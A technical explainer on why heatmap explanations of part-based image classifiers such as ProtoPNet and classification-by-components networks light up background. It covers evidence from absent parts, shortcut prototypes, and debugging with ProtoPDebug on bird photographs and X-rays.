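# Background components in part-based image classifiers and how they mislead heatmap explanations

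## How part-based classifiers decide, and how their heatmaps are drawn

A part-based image classifier is a neural network that sorts images into classes by comparing regions of each image with a set of learned parts and adding up the evidence for each class. In a classifier of birds, one part might be the barred wing of a particular woodpecker. The aim is to let a person follow the decision by seeing that a wing in the image resembles one in a training photograph, and how much that resemblance raises the species' score. To show where a part matches, the software lays a heatmap over the image, often coloured from blue for weak evidence to red for strong.

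A classifier may learn a part of the background, such as a patch of sky, leaves or blank paper. Such a background component can make an explanation look absurd. For example, a classifier may correctly label a scan of a handwritten 4, yet the heatmap is red over the empty space above and below the digit and blue over most of the pen strokes. The classifier may have got the right answer for a bad reason, but the same heatmap can also come from a classifier that works sensibly or from a fault in how the software places the colours.

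### From image to class score

Most part-based classifiers descend from ProtoPNet (prototypical part network). *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li et al., 2018) introduced it and tested it mainly on CUB-200-2011 (CUB), a set of photographs of 200 bird species. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski et al., 2025), a survey of the field, starts from ProtoPNet and gathers 53 papers on such models from leading venues.

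The network takes a 224 × 224 pixel photograph. A series of convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, reduces it to a grid of 7 × 7 cells. Each cell holds a vector that summarises what the filters detected around that part of the image. The vector contains 128, 256 or 512 numbers, a length the designers chose by testing. If the image is divided evenly among the cells, each cell corresponds to a square of 32 × 32 pixels.

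A prototype is a learned part in the form of a vector of the same length. ProtoPNet has ten for each class, which makes 2,000 for the 200 species. The network measures the squared distance between a prototype $p$ and the vector $z$ in each cell, and converts it into a similarity:

$$\mathrm{sim}(z,p)=\log\frac{\lVert z-p\rVert^2+1}{\lVert z-p\rVert^2+\epsilon}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The score falls steeply with distance. If $\epsilon$ is 0.0001, a perfect match scores about 9.2, a squared distance of 1 gives 0.69, and a squared distance of 10 gives less than 0.1.

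The 49 similarities for one prototype form its similarity map. The network keeps only the largest, which measures how well the best cell matches the prototype but not where that cell is. A foot can therefore score as high in the corner of the photograph as in the middle, and a patch of water can score just as high.

The last layer multiplies each of the 2,000 numbers by a weight for each class and adds up the results. At the start of training, a prototype has weight 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class; a later stage of training pushes the −0.5 weights towards zero. In an example from Chen and colleagues, one prototype matched the head in a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker with a similarity of 6.499, and another matched the wing with 4.392. At a weight of 1 each, those two matches would add about 10.9 to the class's total. The network computes a total for each of the 200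 species and predicts the one with the highest total. Later models have changed many details, but this arithmetic is still the point of reference. *Beyond $L_2$* (2026), for example, starts from the same distance, logarithm, maximum and weighted sum.

A patch of background can become a prototype because the training labels name only the species and do not mark which pixels belong to the bird. One term of the training objective pulls at least one cell of every image towards a prototype of the image's own class, and another pushes the cells away from the prototypes of other classes. A cell of seawater can satisfy both terms as well as a cell of plumage does if the sea appears behind one species and seldom behind the rest. Training then replaces each prototype with the nearest cell vector from a training image of its class, so the software can show every prototype as a patch of a real photograph.

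Chen and colleagues observed that when the training patches nearest to a prototype come from a mixture of classes, the prototype usually shows background, and they removed such prototypes automatically. This filter is sensible for sky and foliage that many species share, but it would not remove a prototype of sea that occurs behind only one species.

### From similarity map to heatmap

To draw a heatmap, the software takes the similarity map from just before the maximum step, enlarges it from 7 × 7 to 224 × 224 and lays it over the photograph. Each cell then covers roughly a thousand pixels. ProtoPNet also draws a box, the smallest rectangle that contains the top 5% of the enlarged values. There is always a top 5%, so the method draws a box even when the best match is poor.

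The overlay colours all 49 cells, although only one of them entered the class score. The colours also show similarity before the network applies the weights, so a prototype can match a region strongly and still contribute little to the score, or even count against the class. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, found that the last stage of training turns some prototypes' weights negative for their own class. A red patch over leaves is therefore weak evidence that the classifier relies on them until someone has checked the prototype's weight.

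A heatmap also doesn't show why two patches match. In *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020) altered the colour, shape, texture, contrast and saturation of images one at a time and recorded how far ProtoPNet's similarity scores fell. One prototype, taken from a spotted catbird, matched a patch of a different colour in another species because of texture, contrast and shape, though a person would probably think the prototype stood for something green. Similarly, if a prototype's heatmap highlights a hedge, the prototype might be detecting the hedge itself, or the hedge's speckled texture might happen to resemble speckled plumage.

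Heatmaps of this kind are older than prototypes. Class activation mapping (CAM), which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced, does much the same for ordinary networks. Such a network also ends in a stack of coarse grids, one per feature, where $a_k(i)$ is the strength of feature $k$ in cell $i$. The network adds up each grid over all positions, multiplies the total by a weight $w_{c,k}$ for class $c$, and sums over the features. The order of the additions makes no difference, so one can also combine the features within each cell first and add up the cells afterwards:

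$$M_c(i)=\sum_k w_{c,k}\,a_k(i),\qquad S_c=\sum_i M_c(i)$$

$S_c$ is the class score and $M_c$ is the class activation map, which the software enlarges to the size of the image. The map's values add up to the score, so each value is its cell's contribution. ProtoPNet takes a maximum instead of a sum, so its scores can't be divided among the cells in this way.

Zhou and colleagues tested how taking the maximum affects heatmaps by training two versions of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, on the ImageNet photographs. One averaged over positions and the other took the maximum. With five guesses per image, their classification errors were 13.2% and 13.9%. When they also had to put a box around the object, the errors were 43.0% and 45.3%, a modest gap. Their explanation is that a network trained with averaging does better by responding to the whole object, while with the maximum, a response to one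 distinctive spot is enough. They also blamed a 7 × 7 grid, the size that ProtoPNet uses, for the original GoogLeNet's inaccurate boxes. Responding to only one spot is less of a defect in a part-based classifier, since a prototype for a head is supposed to leave the rest of the bird dark, but that doesn't explain why the background is bright.

Both drawing methods also assume that a cell in the top left of the grid describes the top left of the photograph. But after many convolutional layers, a cell can depend on pixels far outside its own square, and Huang and colleagues point out that this correspondence is not guaranteed.

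### Present parts and absent parts

The classifiers described so far draw evidence only from parts that are present. In the same period, Saralajew, Holdijk and colleagues proposed in *Classification-by-Components* a part-based classifier that can also use the absence of parts as evidence. Its learned parts, called components, are not tied to any class, and each class has its own learned probabilities that determine how it uses them. The paper illustrates this with the digit 1. A vertical bar should be present, and finding one supports the class (positive reasoning). Curves should be absent, and their absence also supports the class (negative reasoning). A serif or bottom stroke appears in only some people's handwriting, so it counts neither for nor against the class (indefinite reasoning).

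In what follows, "negative reasoning" means treating the absence of a part as evidence. In the ProtoPNet literature, Chen and colleagues use the phrase differently, for a negative weight on a part that is present. For example, a patch typical of a cardinal lowers the bird's score for jay. Saralajew, Rana and colleagues (2024) note in *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations* that the field has never settled on one meaning.

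The difference matters a good deal for heatmaps. If a class requires that there be no stroke along the top, the evidence for it lies in the blank area at the top of the image, so software that colours the evidence will colour blank paper. The same can happen with positive reasoning if one of the components is itself a patch of blank paper and the class requires that component. "No stroke here" and "blank paper here" are nearly the same fact, and a model may encode it either way.

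### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its prediction. The paper is about language processing, but the distinction applies equally to images. Whether a heatmap looks right is a poor test of its faithfulness, because a heatmap over a beak may be unfaithful and one over blank paper or sky may be faithful.

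Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, since people can only judge whether an explanation resembles the one they would have given. They also use a hypothetical example to show that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. Suppose a system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and do better at their task, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system works.

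Jacovi and Goldberg think it is better to treat a heatmap as a claim about which parts of the input mattered, and then test that claim. One can erase the regions the heatmap marks as important and see whether the decision changes, or erase the unmarked regions and see whether it stays the same. For a bird on a bright background, that means altering the background. They do not expect any method to pass every such test, and would rather ask how faithful an explanation is for a particular model and particular inputs.

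Part-based classifiers have a special claim to faithfulness because, as Chen and colleagues stress, the network uses its comparisons with prototypes to classify, whereas other methods construct an explanation afterwards. The claim holds for the similarity scores and the weighted sum, but not necessarily for the coloured overlay, which is drawn in a separate step, or for any account of why the network places two patches close together. Saralajew and colleagues seem right to argue, in the 2024 paper, that such models are at best "partially interpretable" because an opaque deep network computes the vectors.

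### Three reasons for a lit background

Heatmaps still often highlight the background. *ProtoMask* (2025) reports that the explanations of two established part-based models, PIP-Net and ProtoPool, fall mostly on the background of the CUB photographs, though the relevance on bird and background was about equally strong. This could have three main causes, and more than one can be at work in the same image. A fix for one may be useless or harmful for another.

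The model may rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not belong to the object, such as water behind a seabird. Shortcuts are hard to notice because they often produce correct answers. *Software and application patterns for explanation methods* (2019) describes a search for shortcuts in VGG16, an ordinary network without prototypes. For each class, it computed the ratio of the relevance that a heatmap method placed inside the box around the object to the relevance outside it. Basketball had the lowest ratio. Even in images that the network classified correctly, the heatmaps did not centre on the ball, so the network may have learned a kind of scene. In such cases, the heatmap correctly shows what the model relies on, and the model needs to be fixed. Its developers can add photographs of the object in other settings, remove the part responsible,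 or keep the background out of the comparison.

Empty surroundings can also carry information about an object by showing where its outline ends and which strokes or features are missing. *ProteinPNet* (2025), which applies prototypes to images of proteins in tissue, includes an artificial dataset where one pattern defines a class. The model uses the white space to establish that this pattern is missing. Training a model to ignore such space would throw away good evidence. The display should change instead, for instance by drawing evidence from absence in a separate map and stating which part was missing. Blank space can still mislead. In an example from *Prototype-based Explainable Neural Networks with Channel-specific Reasoning for Geospatial Learning Tasks* (2026), a network classified a 2 as a 3 because blank areas in the test image matched blank areas in a prototype.

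Finally, the model may use the object while the drawing method puts the colour somewhere else. Enlarging a 7 × 7 map works only if each cell describes the pixels beneath it. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (Sacha, Jura and colleagues, 2023) shows a case where changing the background outside the highlighted box moves the box. *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023) reports that the share of prototypes counted as irrelevant in one model drops from 35.4% to 0.5% with a more faithful drawing method. A developer who responded to the first figure by deleting a third of the prototypes, rather than replacing the drawing method, would damage a model that had little wrong with it.

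## A digit classifier in which blank paper counts as evidence

Handwritten digits are a good first example because the background in a scan shows only that nobody wrote there. The classification-by-components network (CBC), which Saralajew and colleagues published in 2019, has explicit terms for evidence from missing strokes, so one can trace that evidence from the scan to the heatmap's colours.

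### How a missing part raises a score

The network first measures how well each component matches the image. A feature extractor, here a small convolutional network, turns the image and the component each into a vector, and a detection function compares the two. Saralajew and colleagues used the cosine of the angle between the vectors and replaced negative values with zero. The result is the detection probability $d_k(x)$ of component $k$ in image $x$, which lies between 0 and 1 and equals 1 if the vectors are the same.

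The extractor processes components the same way as images, so a component can be a small picture whose pixels change during training. After training, anyone can look at the picture directly, without the training patches that ProtoPNet needs.

Each class $c$ has three reasoning probabilities for each component: $r^+_{c,k}$ for positive, $r^-_{c,k}$ for negative and $r^0_{c,k}$ for indefinite reasoning. The three add up to one, and the score of the class is

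$$p_c(x)=\frac{\sum_k\left[r^+_{c,k}\,d_k(x)+r^-_{c,k}\,(1-d_k(x))\right]}{\sum_k\left(1-r^0_{c,k}\right)}$$

A required component contributes its detection probability to the numerator, and a forbidden component contributes one minus that probability. The denominator is the sum of the components' importance weights, so the score is a weighted average between 0 and 1.

In the earlier example of the digit 1, suppose each kind of reasoning has probability 1 and the network detects the required bar at 0.9, the forbidden curve at 0.2 and the optional serif at 0.7. With these invented numbers, the score is (0.9 + (1 − 0.2))/2 = 0.85. The curve's absence contributes almost half of that score. The optional serif is left out of both the numerator and the denominator.

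The scores of different classes do not have to add up to one. An image can meet the requirements for both a 4 and a 9.

To test whether a network would use absence as evidence, Saralajew and colleagues gave it fewer components than classes. They trained on MNIST, a standard set of small scans of handwritten digits, with components as large as the whole image. With ten components, training nearly always produced one per digit, and each class depended only on the presence of its own component. With nine, the 1 had no component of its own. Its class used weak positive reasoning over four components and relied mostly on the absence of a fifth, which looked like an 8. This makes sense because an 8 is all curves and takes the most ink, while a 1 has no curves and takes the least. Both versions classified about 99.3% of the test digits correctly.

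A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Saralajew and colleagues objected that these components were whole digits, not the generic parts promised in the introduction. That is a fair description of this experiment, but another experiment in the paper, the one that matters for heatmaps, used small patches.

### The same calculation at every position

With small patches, the network can ask for different things in different places. A class might require a horizontal stroke in the middle of the image and forbid the same stroke at the top. The class formula now applies separately at each position $i$, and the final score is a weighted average over positions:

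$$p_c(x)=\sum_i \alpha_{c,i}\,p_{c,i}(x),\qquad \sum_i\alpha_{c,i}=1$$

Here $p_{c,i}$ is the score of class $c$ at position $i$, and $\alpha_{c,i}$ is the weight of that position, which Saralajew and colleagues call a pixel probability.

The researchers used eight components of 7 × 7 pixels and hoped these would become four quarter circles, two diagonal lines, a horizontal line and a vertical one. An MNIST scan measures 28 × 28 pixels, so each component fits in 22 × 22 places. The network kept the best match in each block of 3 × 3 places, which left a grid of 7 × 7 positions. Each position depends on only 9 × 9 pixels, so misplaced heatmap colours are much less of a worry than in deep networks for photographs. If the heatmap is bright over blank paper, the network did use that paper.

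Each class also had two alternative sets of reasoning probabilities, and the classifier used whichever fit better. This allows for two ways of writing the same digit.

One version of the network learned the position weights during training, while the other used the same weight, 1/49, at every position. They were about equally accurate, at 97.33% on average over three runs, but they classified in very different ways.

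With equal weights, the score can reach 1 only if all 49 positions score 1. Many positions in a scan are blank, so the class needs requirements that blank paper meets. It can forbid strokes there, or require a component that resembles blank paper if the network has one. It cannot ignore the position altogether. Indefinite reasoning lets a class ignore individual components, but the denominator of the formula scales up the remaining reasoning, and the position still counts for its full 1/49. A network with trained weights can avoid this by setting the position's weight close to zero.

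Equal weights also raise the scores of the wrong classes. The corners of the page are blank for nearly every digit, so nearly every class can gain points from them. Saralajew and colleagues report that any two digits often overlap by around 50% at this coarse resolution, and that all classes had fairly high scores as a result. Training did not penalize these high scores as long as the correct class scored at least 0.3 above the best wrong one.

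### Four maps in place of one

A class can require or forbid a component, and the network can detect the component or fail to detect it. That gives four combinations, and Saralajew and colleagues draw a separate heatmap for each:

| | The network detects the part | The network does not detect the part |
|---|---|---|
| **The class requires the part** | positive agreement: evidence for the class | positive disagreement: evidence against it |
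| **The class forbids the part** | negative disagreement: evidence against it | negative agreement: evidence for the class |

The software draws the map of positive agreement, for example, by multiplying each detection probability by the matching $r^+$ and dividing by the denominator of the class formula. It then adds up the components at each position and enlarges the grid to the size of the image. At every position, the values of the four maps add up to 1. The two agreement maps together give the position's score, and the two disagreement maps together give the difference between that score and 1. The software can also darken positions with little weight.

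The same method can show the ideal pattern for a class without an input image. For the network with trained weights, the ideal 4 has a corner on the left and no stroke at the top or bottom. A 9 has similar requirements but also needs the top stroke. Training left the network with a minimal set of checks that separates the digits. If software combines the two kinds of agreement for this 4 in a single picture, it produces the puzzling heatmap from the beginning of the report, with bright paper and dark strokes, even though the network is working as it was trained to.

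The network with equal weights learned complete digit shapes through positive reasoning. It also used negative reasoning for what Saralajew and colleagues call "sanity checks", such as checking that no stroke runs across the top of a 4.

They then attacked both networks by searching for small changes to an image that would make the network misclassify it. For the network with trained weights, altering a few pixels in the region of the top bar was enough. This changed a single value in the grid of detections, which made the image both a 4 and a 9. The four maps make the failure easy to follow. The top of the image lit up as a forbidden stroke in the map of negative disagreement for the 4, and as a required stroke in the map of positive agreement for the 9.

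That would not work against equal weights, because changing a single position can shift the score by at most 0.02. The attack on this network instead spread noise over the background, which reduced the contrast of the whole image. The network no longer clearly detected the upper part of the 4, and it partly detected strokes at the top and bottom that were not in the original image. The score was also lower to begin with, at only about 0.8 for the unaltered 4.

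Saralajew and colleagues conclude that both networks are highly sensitive to changes in the background, and they blame the features that the extractor computes. This seems right. It is reasonable to use the blank paper above a 4 as evidence, because a stroke there would turn the 4 into a 9, but a few faint pixels should not count as a stroke. Developers would therefore do better to improve stroke detection than to train the network to ignore blank paper, and they should also stop a class from depending on so few positions.

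### Three models with the same scores and different heatmaps

The learned patches in this experiment resembled strokes, arcs and line endings, so blank paper supports a class through negative reasoning, in which the absence of a patch counts as evidence. A small constructed example shows that you can tell little from the scores about whether a network forbids strokes or requires blank paper.

Take a grid of 3 × 3 cells in which a 1 fills the centre column and the six cells at the sides are blank. There are two components, "stroke" and "blank". Call their detection probabilities in a cell $s$ and $b$, and assume for now that a cell is blank exactly to the extent that it has no stroke, so that $b = 1 - s$. All nine cells have equal weight. Three models define the class 1 as follows:

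- Model A requires blank at the sides and stroke in the centre.
- Model B forbids stroke at the sides and requires stroke in the centre.
- Model C requires blank at the sides and forbids blank in the centre.

A clean 1 meets every requirement in all three models, so each scores it 9/9 = 1. If a stray stroke appears in one side cell, that cell scores 0 in all three models, because Models A and C require a blank there and Model B forbids a stroke. Each model then gives the image 8/9.

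The usual heatmap shows only positive agreement. For the clean 1, it highlights all nine cells in Model A, the three stroke cells in Model B and the six background cells in Model C. Someone who saw only these heatmaps would probably trust Model B, doubt Model A and reject Model C for ignoring the digit. The share of positive evidence that lies on the background is two thirds for Model A, zero for Model B and 100% for Model C.

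Yet the three models give the same score to any image of strokes and blanks. A side cell contributes $b/9$ to the score if the class requires blank and $(1-s)/9$ if it forbids stroke. These are equal under the assumption that $b = 1-s$. A centre cell contributes $s/9$ if the class requires stroke and $(1-b)/9$ if it forbids blank, which are equal for the same reason. The three models are therefore the same function, so they have the same accuracy and errors on any test set and respond identically to any change made with ink or blank paper. For instance, each gives an empty page 6/9.

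A fourth model could forbid stroke at the sides and blank in the centre. It would also give the same scores, and its positive heatmap would be completely dark.

So a dark region in a positive heatmap doesn't show that the model ignores that region. In Model B's heatmap the background is dark, but a stray stroke at the side lowers the model's score as much as it lowers Model A's. In Model C's heatmap the digit is dark, but erasing one cell of the centre column lowers the score to 8/9, as it does for the other models.

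### A grey patch separates the models

The models are equivalent only when every patch is either stroke or blank. Suppose someone pastes in a grey patch that matches neither component, so that $s$ and $b$ are both 0. A class that requires a part in this cell gets no credit, while a class that forbids one gets full credit because the part is missing.

| Model | Cells lit in the positive heatmap of a 1 | Score with a stray stroke at one side cell | Score with a grey patch at one side cell | Score with a grey patch at one centre cell |
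|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | all nine | 8/9 | 8/9 | 8/9 |
| B | the three stroke cells | 8/9 | 1 | 8/9 |
| C | the six background cells | 8/9 | 8/9 | 1 |

The patch at the side singles out Model B, and the patch in the centre singles out Model C. Together they also identify the fourth model, which would score 1 both times. A grey patch therefore distinguishes a model that requires blank paper from one that forbids strokes. Model A would penalise a coffee stain beside the digit, but Model B would not unless the stain resembled a stroke.

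In a trained network the detection probabilities will rarely be exactly 0 or 1. The difference between Model B and Model A after a change to one side cell is then

$$\frac{(1-s)-b}{9}=\frac{1-s-b}{9}$$

The further $s + b$ is from 1, the more informative the probe. A grey patch that looks like neither stroke nor blank to a person would still reveal nothing if the network detected it as stroke at 0.7 and as blank at 0.3. Experiments on a real network should therefore record the detection probabilities along with the score.

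The patch's position also matters. In a CBC with trained weights, a position with a weight near zero will not respond to any patch. With equal weights on a 7 × 7 grid, the largest possible response from a single position is about 0.02, so it would be better to change several positions at once.

### Showing positive and negative evidence together

The example is a fairly strong argument for showing both agreement maps side by side on the same colour scale. For the clean 1, the positive and negative maps add up to nine lit cells in every model, which correctly shows that all nine cells affect the score. The division between the two maps shows what the model responds to in each cell. In Model B, the six side cells appear in the negative map with the label "no stroke here". A reader can judge whether this is a sensible requirement for a 1, which is hard to do with a patch of red over blank paper.

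The disagreement maps are useful when the score is low. After the stray stroke is added, Model B's map of negative disagreement highlights only one cell, and the digit remains fully supported.

Class activation mapping (CAM) doesn't provide this. Saralajew and colleagues regard it as similar to their own maps and say that theirs extend it by making disagreement visible. Judging by the algebra, CAM's larger gap seems to be evidence from absence. In Model B, a side cell contributes $(1-s)/9$, or a constant 1/9 minus $s/9$. An ordinary network could represent this with a negative weight on the stroke feature and a constant added to the class score. In the CAM heatmap of a clean 1, the side cells are zero because they have no stroke, and the constants, which add up to 6/9 of the score, are missing. CAM shows a forbidden stroke as a negative value when it is present, but when it is absent, the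 map gives no sign that the model checks for it.

A network with a constant in its last layer can also treat absence as evidence, although the usual heatmap leaves the constant out. So Saralajew and colleagues' claim that ordinary networks can only reason positively, because their features are never negative, seems too strong.

Colours in CAM heatmaps are also hard to compare between images. *CAPE* (Chowdhury, Liao and colleagues, 2024) points out that such a heatmap shows only the relative importance of regions. In a CBC, a value of 0.8 means that a position meets 80% of the class's requirements, in any image and for any class.

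Other designs offer negative evidence as an alternative to positive evidence. *SCOUTER* (Li, 2021) describes a classifier that finds the regions supporting either positive or negative patterns for each class, and its designers choose which of the two it learns. Showing only one kind of evidence may give cleaner pictures, but a reader then cannot tell Model B from a model that ignores the sides of the image.

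### From digits to photographs

MNIST is an easy test, and another NeurIPS reviewer of the work by Saralajew and colleagues complained that a component for such images could be as simple as a single pixel. The 2019 paper does include one experiment on ImageNet photographs, in which absence played an even larger part. The network had 5,000 components, taken from the centres of five training images for each of 1,000 classes, on top of an existing feature extractor that training left unchanged. At the start, no component had a negative reasoning probability above about 0.19. After training, the average class had about 5 components whose presence counted as evidence with a probability above 0.75, and about 2,782 whose absence did with a probability that high. A positive heatmap for one of these classes would therefore cover about 5 components and omit more than 2,700 others.

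Saralajew and colleagues suspect that the missing parts establish a rough category and the present parts refine it, but they did not test this. The network put the correct class among its five best guesses 82.4% of the time. That is about as accurate as AlexNet, a network from 2012, and much less accurate than the best classifiers when the paper came out.

In the 2024 paper, Saralajew and colleagues identified a flaw in the original formula. If a class requires a single component with probability 0.9 and is otherwise indifferent, and the network fully detects that component, the score is 0.9/0.9 = 1. If the class is almost entirely indifferent and requires the component with a probability of only 0.001, the score is still 0.001/0.001 = 1. The network can therefore be completely confident based on almost no reasoning. The flaw also made training harder, because many poor solutions produce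 the same ideal output.

The flaw also affects the heatmaps, which use the reasoning probabilities after the division. A position where the class has a 99.9% probability of indifference can therefore still appear in full red. The same rescaling prevented the network with equal weights from ignoring blank corners.

The revised network has no indefinite reasoning. Each class instead distributes a fixed budget of attention over the components. If $b_{c,k}$ is the share that class $c$ gives to component $k$, and $r_{c,k}$ is the probability that the component has to be present, the score is

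$$p_c(x)=\sum_k b_{c,k}\left[r_{c,k}\,d_k(x)+(1-r_{c,k})(1-d_k(x))\right],\qquad \sum_k b_{c,k}=1$$

A class can still ignore a component by giving it a share of zero, but that share must then go to other components. A component with $r = 0.5$ contributes half of its share whether it is present or not, so a class that uses one can no longer reach a score of 1. A class reaches that score only if it definitely requires each component it uses to be present or absent, and the image meets all of these requirements.

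Saralajew and colleagues tested the new formula by replacing only the last layer of PIP-Net, a model that allows no negative weights. They also trained a version that used only positive reasoning, similar to what a reviewer had requested in 2019. On CUB's bird photographs, accuracy was 87.8% with both kinds of reasoning and 28.6% with positive reasoning alone. The figures were 93.0% and 25.3% on photographs of cars, and 93.9% and 69.5% on photographs of pets.

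Saralajew and colleagues attribute the gain in accuracy to negative reasoning. That is true for networks of this design, but the original PIP-Net uses only positive evidence and still reaches 84.3% on CUB. The difference is that its weights do not have to add up to one. They average 14.1 for the blue jay and 8.7 for the green jay, for example, so a weak match can make a large contribution. Saralajew and colleagues object that the part with the best match may then not decide the class. In one of their examples, PIP-Net mistakes a fish crow for a raven because a large weight on a hooked beak outweighs a better match with the crow's feathers.

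A classifier may need some way to make small differences count, such as the large weights in PIP-Net or the negative reasoning in the revised CBC. The results from the small MNIST networks, which have no feature extractor, are consistent with this. When the weights had to add up to one, accuracy was 77.3% with positive reasoning alone and 87.4% with both positive and negative reasoning. A comparable network with unrestricted weights reached 92.2%.

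In PIP-Net, a heatmap of positive evidence omits no evidence from absent parts, though it can still mislead if it ignores the weights. In the revised CBC, such a heatmap does omit evidence from absent parts, and without that kind of evidence the network would misclassify most birds. One published explanation is for a vermilion flycatcher, a small red bird that resembles a cardinal. Its pointed beak counts as positive evidence, and the absence of a cardinal's broad beak counts as negative evidence. If the software showed only the pointed beak, a reader would not learn how the network ruled out the cardinal.

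It is less clear where the software should draw the missing beak. For photographs, the revised network uses global max pooling, as ProtoPNet does, which keeps only the best match for each component in the whole image. A low value means there is no broad beak anywhere in the photograph. A person would point to the flycatcher's own beak, but the calculation gives no position for the absence, and colouring the entire image would not help. It is better to state this evidence in words beside the picture, such as "no broad beak found", with the amount it added to the score.

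Within a single cell, the presence of background is equivalent to the absence of an object, but pooling also ends this equivalence. Over a whole image, a high best match for blank means that at least one cell is blank, while a low best match for stroke means that every cell is free of strokes. Nearly every scan of a digit meets the first condition, and only an empty page meets the second. A pooled network cannot represent "no stroke at the top" unless its components encode position, so it would have to separate a 4 from a 9 in some other way. Saralajew and colleagues list restoring spatial information as an open problem and note that the original CBC had partly solved it.

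## Bird and X-ray classifiers that learned sky, leaves and scan labels as parts

The blank paper around a digit can only show where strokes are missing, but the background of a bird photograph contains things like sea or branches, and some of these may be typical of one species in the training photographs. A part-based classifier can then learn the sea as a part of the albatross. Anyone who looks at the prototypes can notice this mistake and try to correct it. *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues, 2022) proposed a method for this called ProtoPDebug and tested it on birds and chest X-rays. The paper uses the word "confounders" for what this report calls shortcuts.

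### Why training accepts background as a part

The first stage of ProtoPNet's training minimises three terms together. One is the cross-entropy, the usual penalty for wrong classifications. The other two are the pull towards prototypes of the image's own species and the push away from all others, which Chen and colleagues call the cluster cost and the separation cost:

$$\mathrm{Clst}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{p\in P_{y_i}}\min_{z\in Z_i}\lVert z-p\rVert^2,\qquad \mathrm{Sep}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{p\notin P_{y_i}}\min_{z\in Z_i}\lVert z-p\rVert^2$$

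Here $Z_i$ contains the 49 cell vectors of training image $i$, $y_i$ is the image's species, and $P_{y_i}$ contains the prototypes of that species.

Neither formula depends on whether a cell contains any of the bird, so seawater that appears behind only one species can satisfy both. It may even satisfy them better than the bird's head, whose appearance varies with pose and lighting. The cross-entropy does not prevent this either, because such water predicts the label correctly throughout the training set.

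Prototypes can duplicate each other because the objective has no term that rewards differences between them, and the cluster cost requires only one prototype of the species to be close to each image. In one experiment by Bontempelli and colleagues, both prototypes for a species learned the same coloured square, which the researchers had pasted into the photographs.

Bontempelli and colleagues noticed that projection, the later step that turns prototypes into real training patches, moved the prototypes even closer to the shortcuts. They switched projection off in their experiments because it would have biased the results against the uncorrected ProtoPNet. That seems fair to the baseline, but it leaves them with prototypes that are not exact copies of training patches, and elsewhere they rely on projection to keep prototypes understandable.

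Cropping the photographs doesn't solve the problem, because a rectangular box around a bird still includes some sky or foliage. Chen and colleagues trained most of their bird classifiers on images cropped this way, and Bontempelli and colleagues did the same.

### What ProtoPNet's pruning rule removes

ProtoPNet's automatic filter deletes prototypes whose nearest training patches come from a mixture of species. Like the separation cost used in training, it favours patches exclusive to one species, so it keeps background that is a good clue to the species. The sea behind a single species passes the filter, as would a blue square pasted into every photograph of one species. The filter needs no human labour and can tidy up the explanations by removing background that is a poor clue, but it does not protect against shortcuts.

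### Marking the parts to forget

In ProtoPDebug, a person makes the judgement instead. For each prototype, the software shows the training images that match it most strongly (five for birds, ten for X-rays) and highlights the matching region in each. The person can mark a region to be forgotten or kept, or leave it unmarked.

The feature extractor turns each marked patch into a vector. Vectors to forget go into a list $F_c$ for class $c$, or into the lists of all classes if the shortcut is something like an image artefact. Vectors to keep go into a list $G_c$. The network then trains further with two additional terms, where $C$ is the number of classes and sim is the similarity function from ProtoPNet:

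$$\ell_{\mathrm{for}}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}\max_{p\in P_c,\,f\in F_c}\mathrm{sim}(f,p),\qquad \ell_{\mathrm{rem}}=-\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}\min_{p\in P_c,\,g\in G_c}\mathrm{sim}(g,p)$$

For each class, the forgetting loss $\ell_{\mathrm{for}}$ penalises the closest match between a prototype and a forbidden patch. The remembering loss $\ell_{\mathrm{rem}}$ rewards a higher similarity for the weakest match between a prototype and a patch to keep. The complete objective is

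$$\ell_{\mathrm{ProtoPNet}}+\lambda_{\mathrm f}\,\ell_{\mathrm{for}}+\lambda_{\mathrm r}\,\ell_{\mathrm{rem}}$$

For the bird classifier, Bontempelli and colleagues set $\lambda_{\mathrm f}$ to 100 and $\lambda_{\mathrm r}$ to zero. After each round of training, the person inspects the new prototypes, and the process ends when no shortcuts are left to mark.

The forgetting loss mainly penalizes prototypes that are very close to a forbidden patch. With the constant $\epsilon$ at $10^{-8}$, as in these experiments, an exact match has a similarity of 18.4, but at a squared distance of only 0.1 the similarity falls to 2.4. A prototype that has moved a moderate distance away therefore incurs little penalty, even if it now matches a different kind of sky. This may be one reason new background prototypes appeared after some of the corrections.

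Bontempelli and colleagues give two reasons not to simply delete a bad prototype. Retraining the whole network afterwards can let another prototype learn the same shortcut. Retraining only the last layer leaves it with the remaining prototypes, which may be useless because the network never needed them. To check this, they added a loss term that forces the prototypes of a class to differ. One of a species' two prototypes then matched the pasted square, and the other matched nothing recognisable.

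### Birds with coloured squares

The first experiment used five species from CUB: three albatrosses, the groove-billed ani and the crested auklet. Bontempelli and colleagues pasted a coloured square at a random position into every training photograph of three of these species, with a different colour for each species. The test photographs had no squares, so a network that relied on the squares would do well in training and badly in the test.

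ProtoPDebug received one example patch for each of the three squares. The researchers compared it with an uncorrected ProtoPNet, a ProtoPNet trained on photographs without squares, and IAIA-BL, an earlier method that learns from masks drawn on individual images. They ran IAIA-BL with masks for three images and for 5%, 20% and 100% of the training images.

All the networks classified the training images almost perfectly. On the test images, the uncorrected ProtoPNet did much worse than the ProtoPNet trained without squares, while ProtoPDebug did as well as the network trained without squares. IAIA-BL with three masks did no better than the uncorrected network, and even with a mask for every image it did worse than the one trained without squares.

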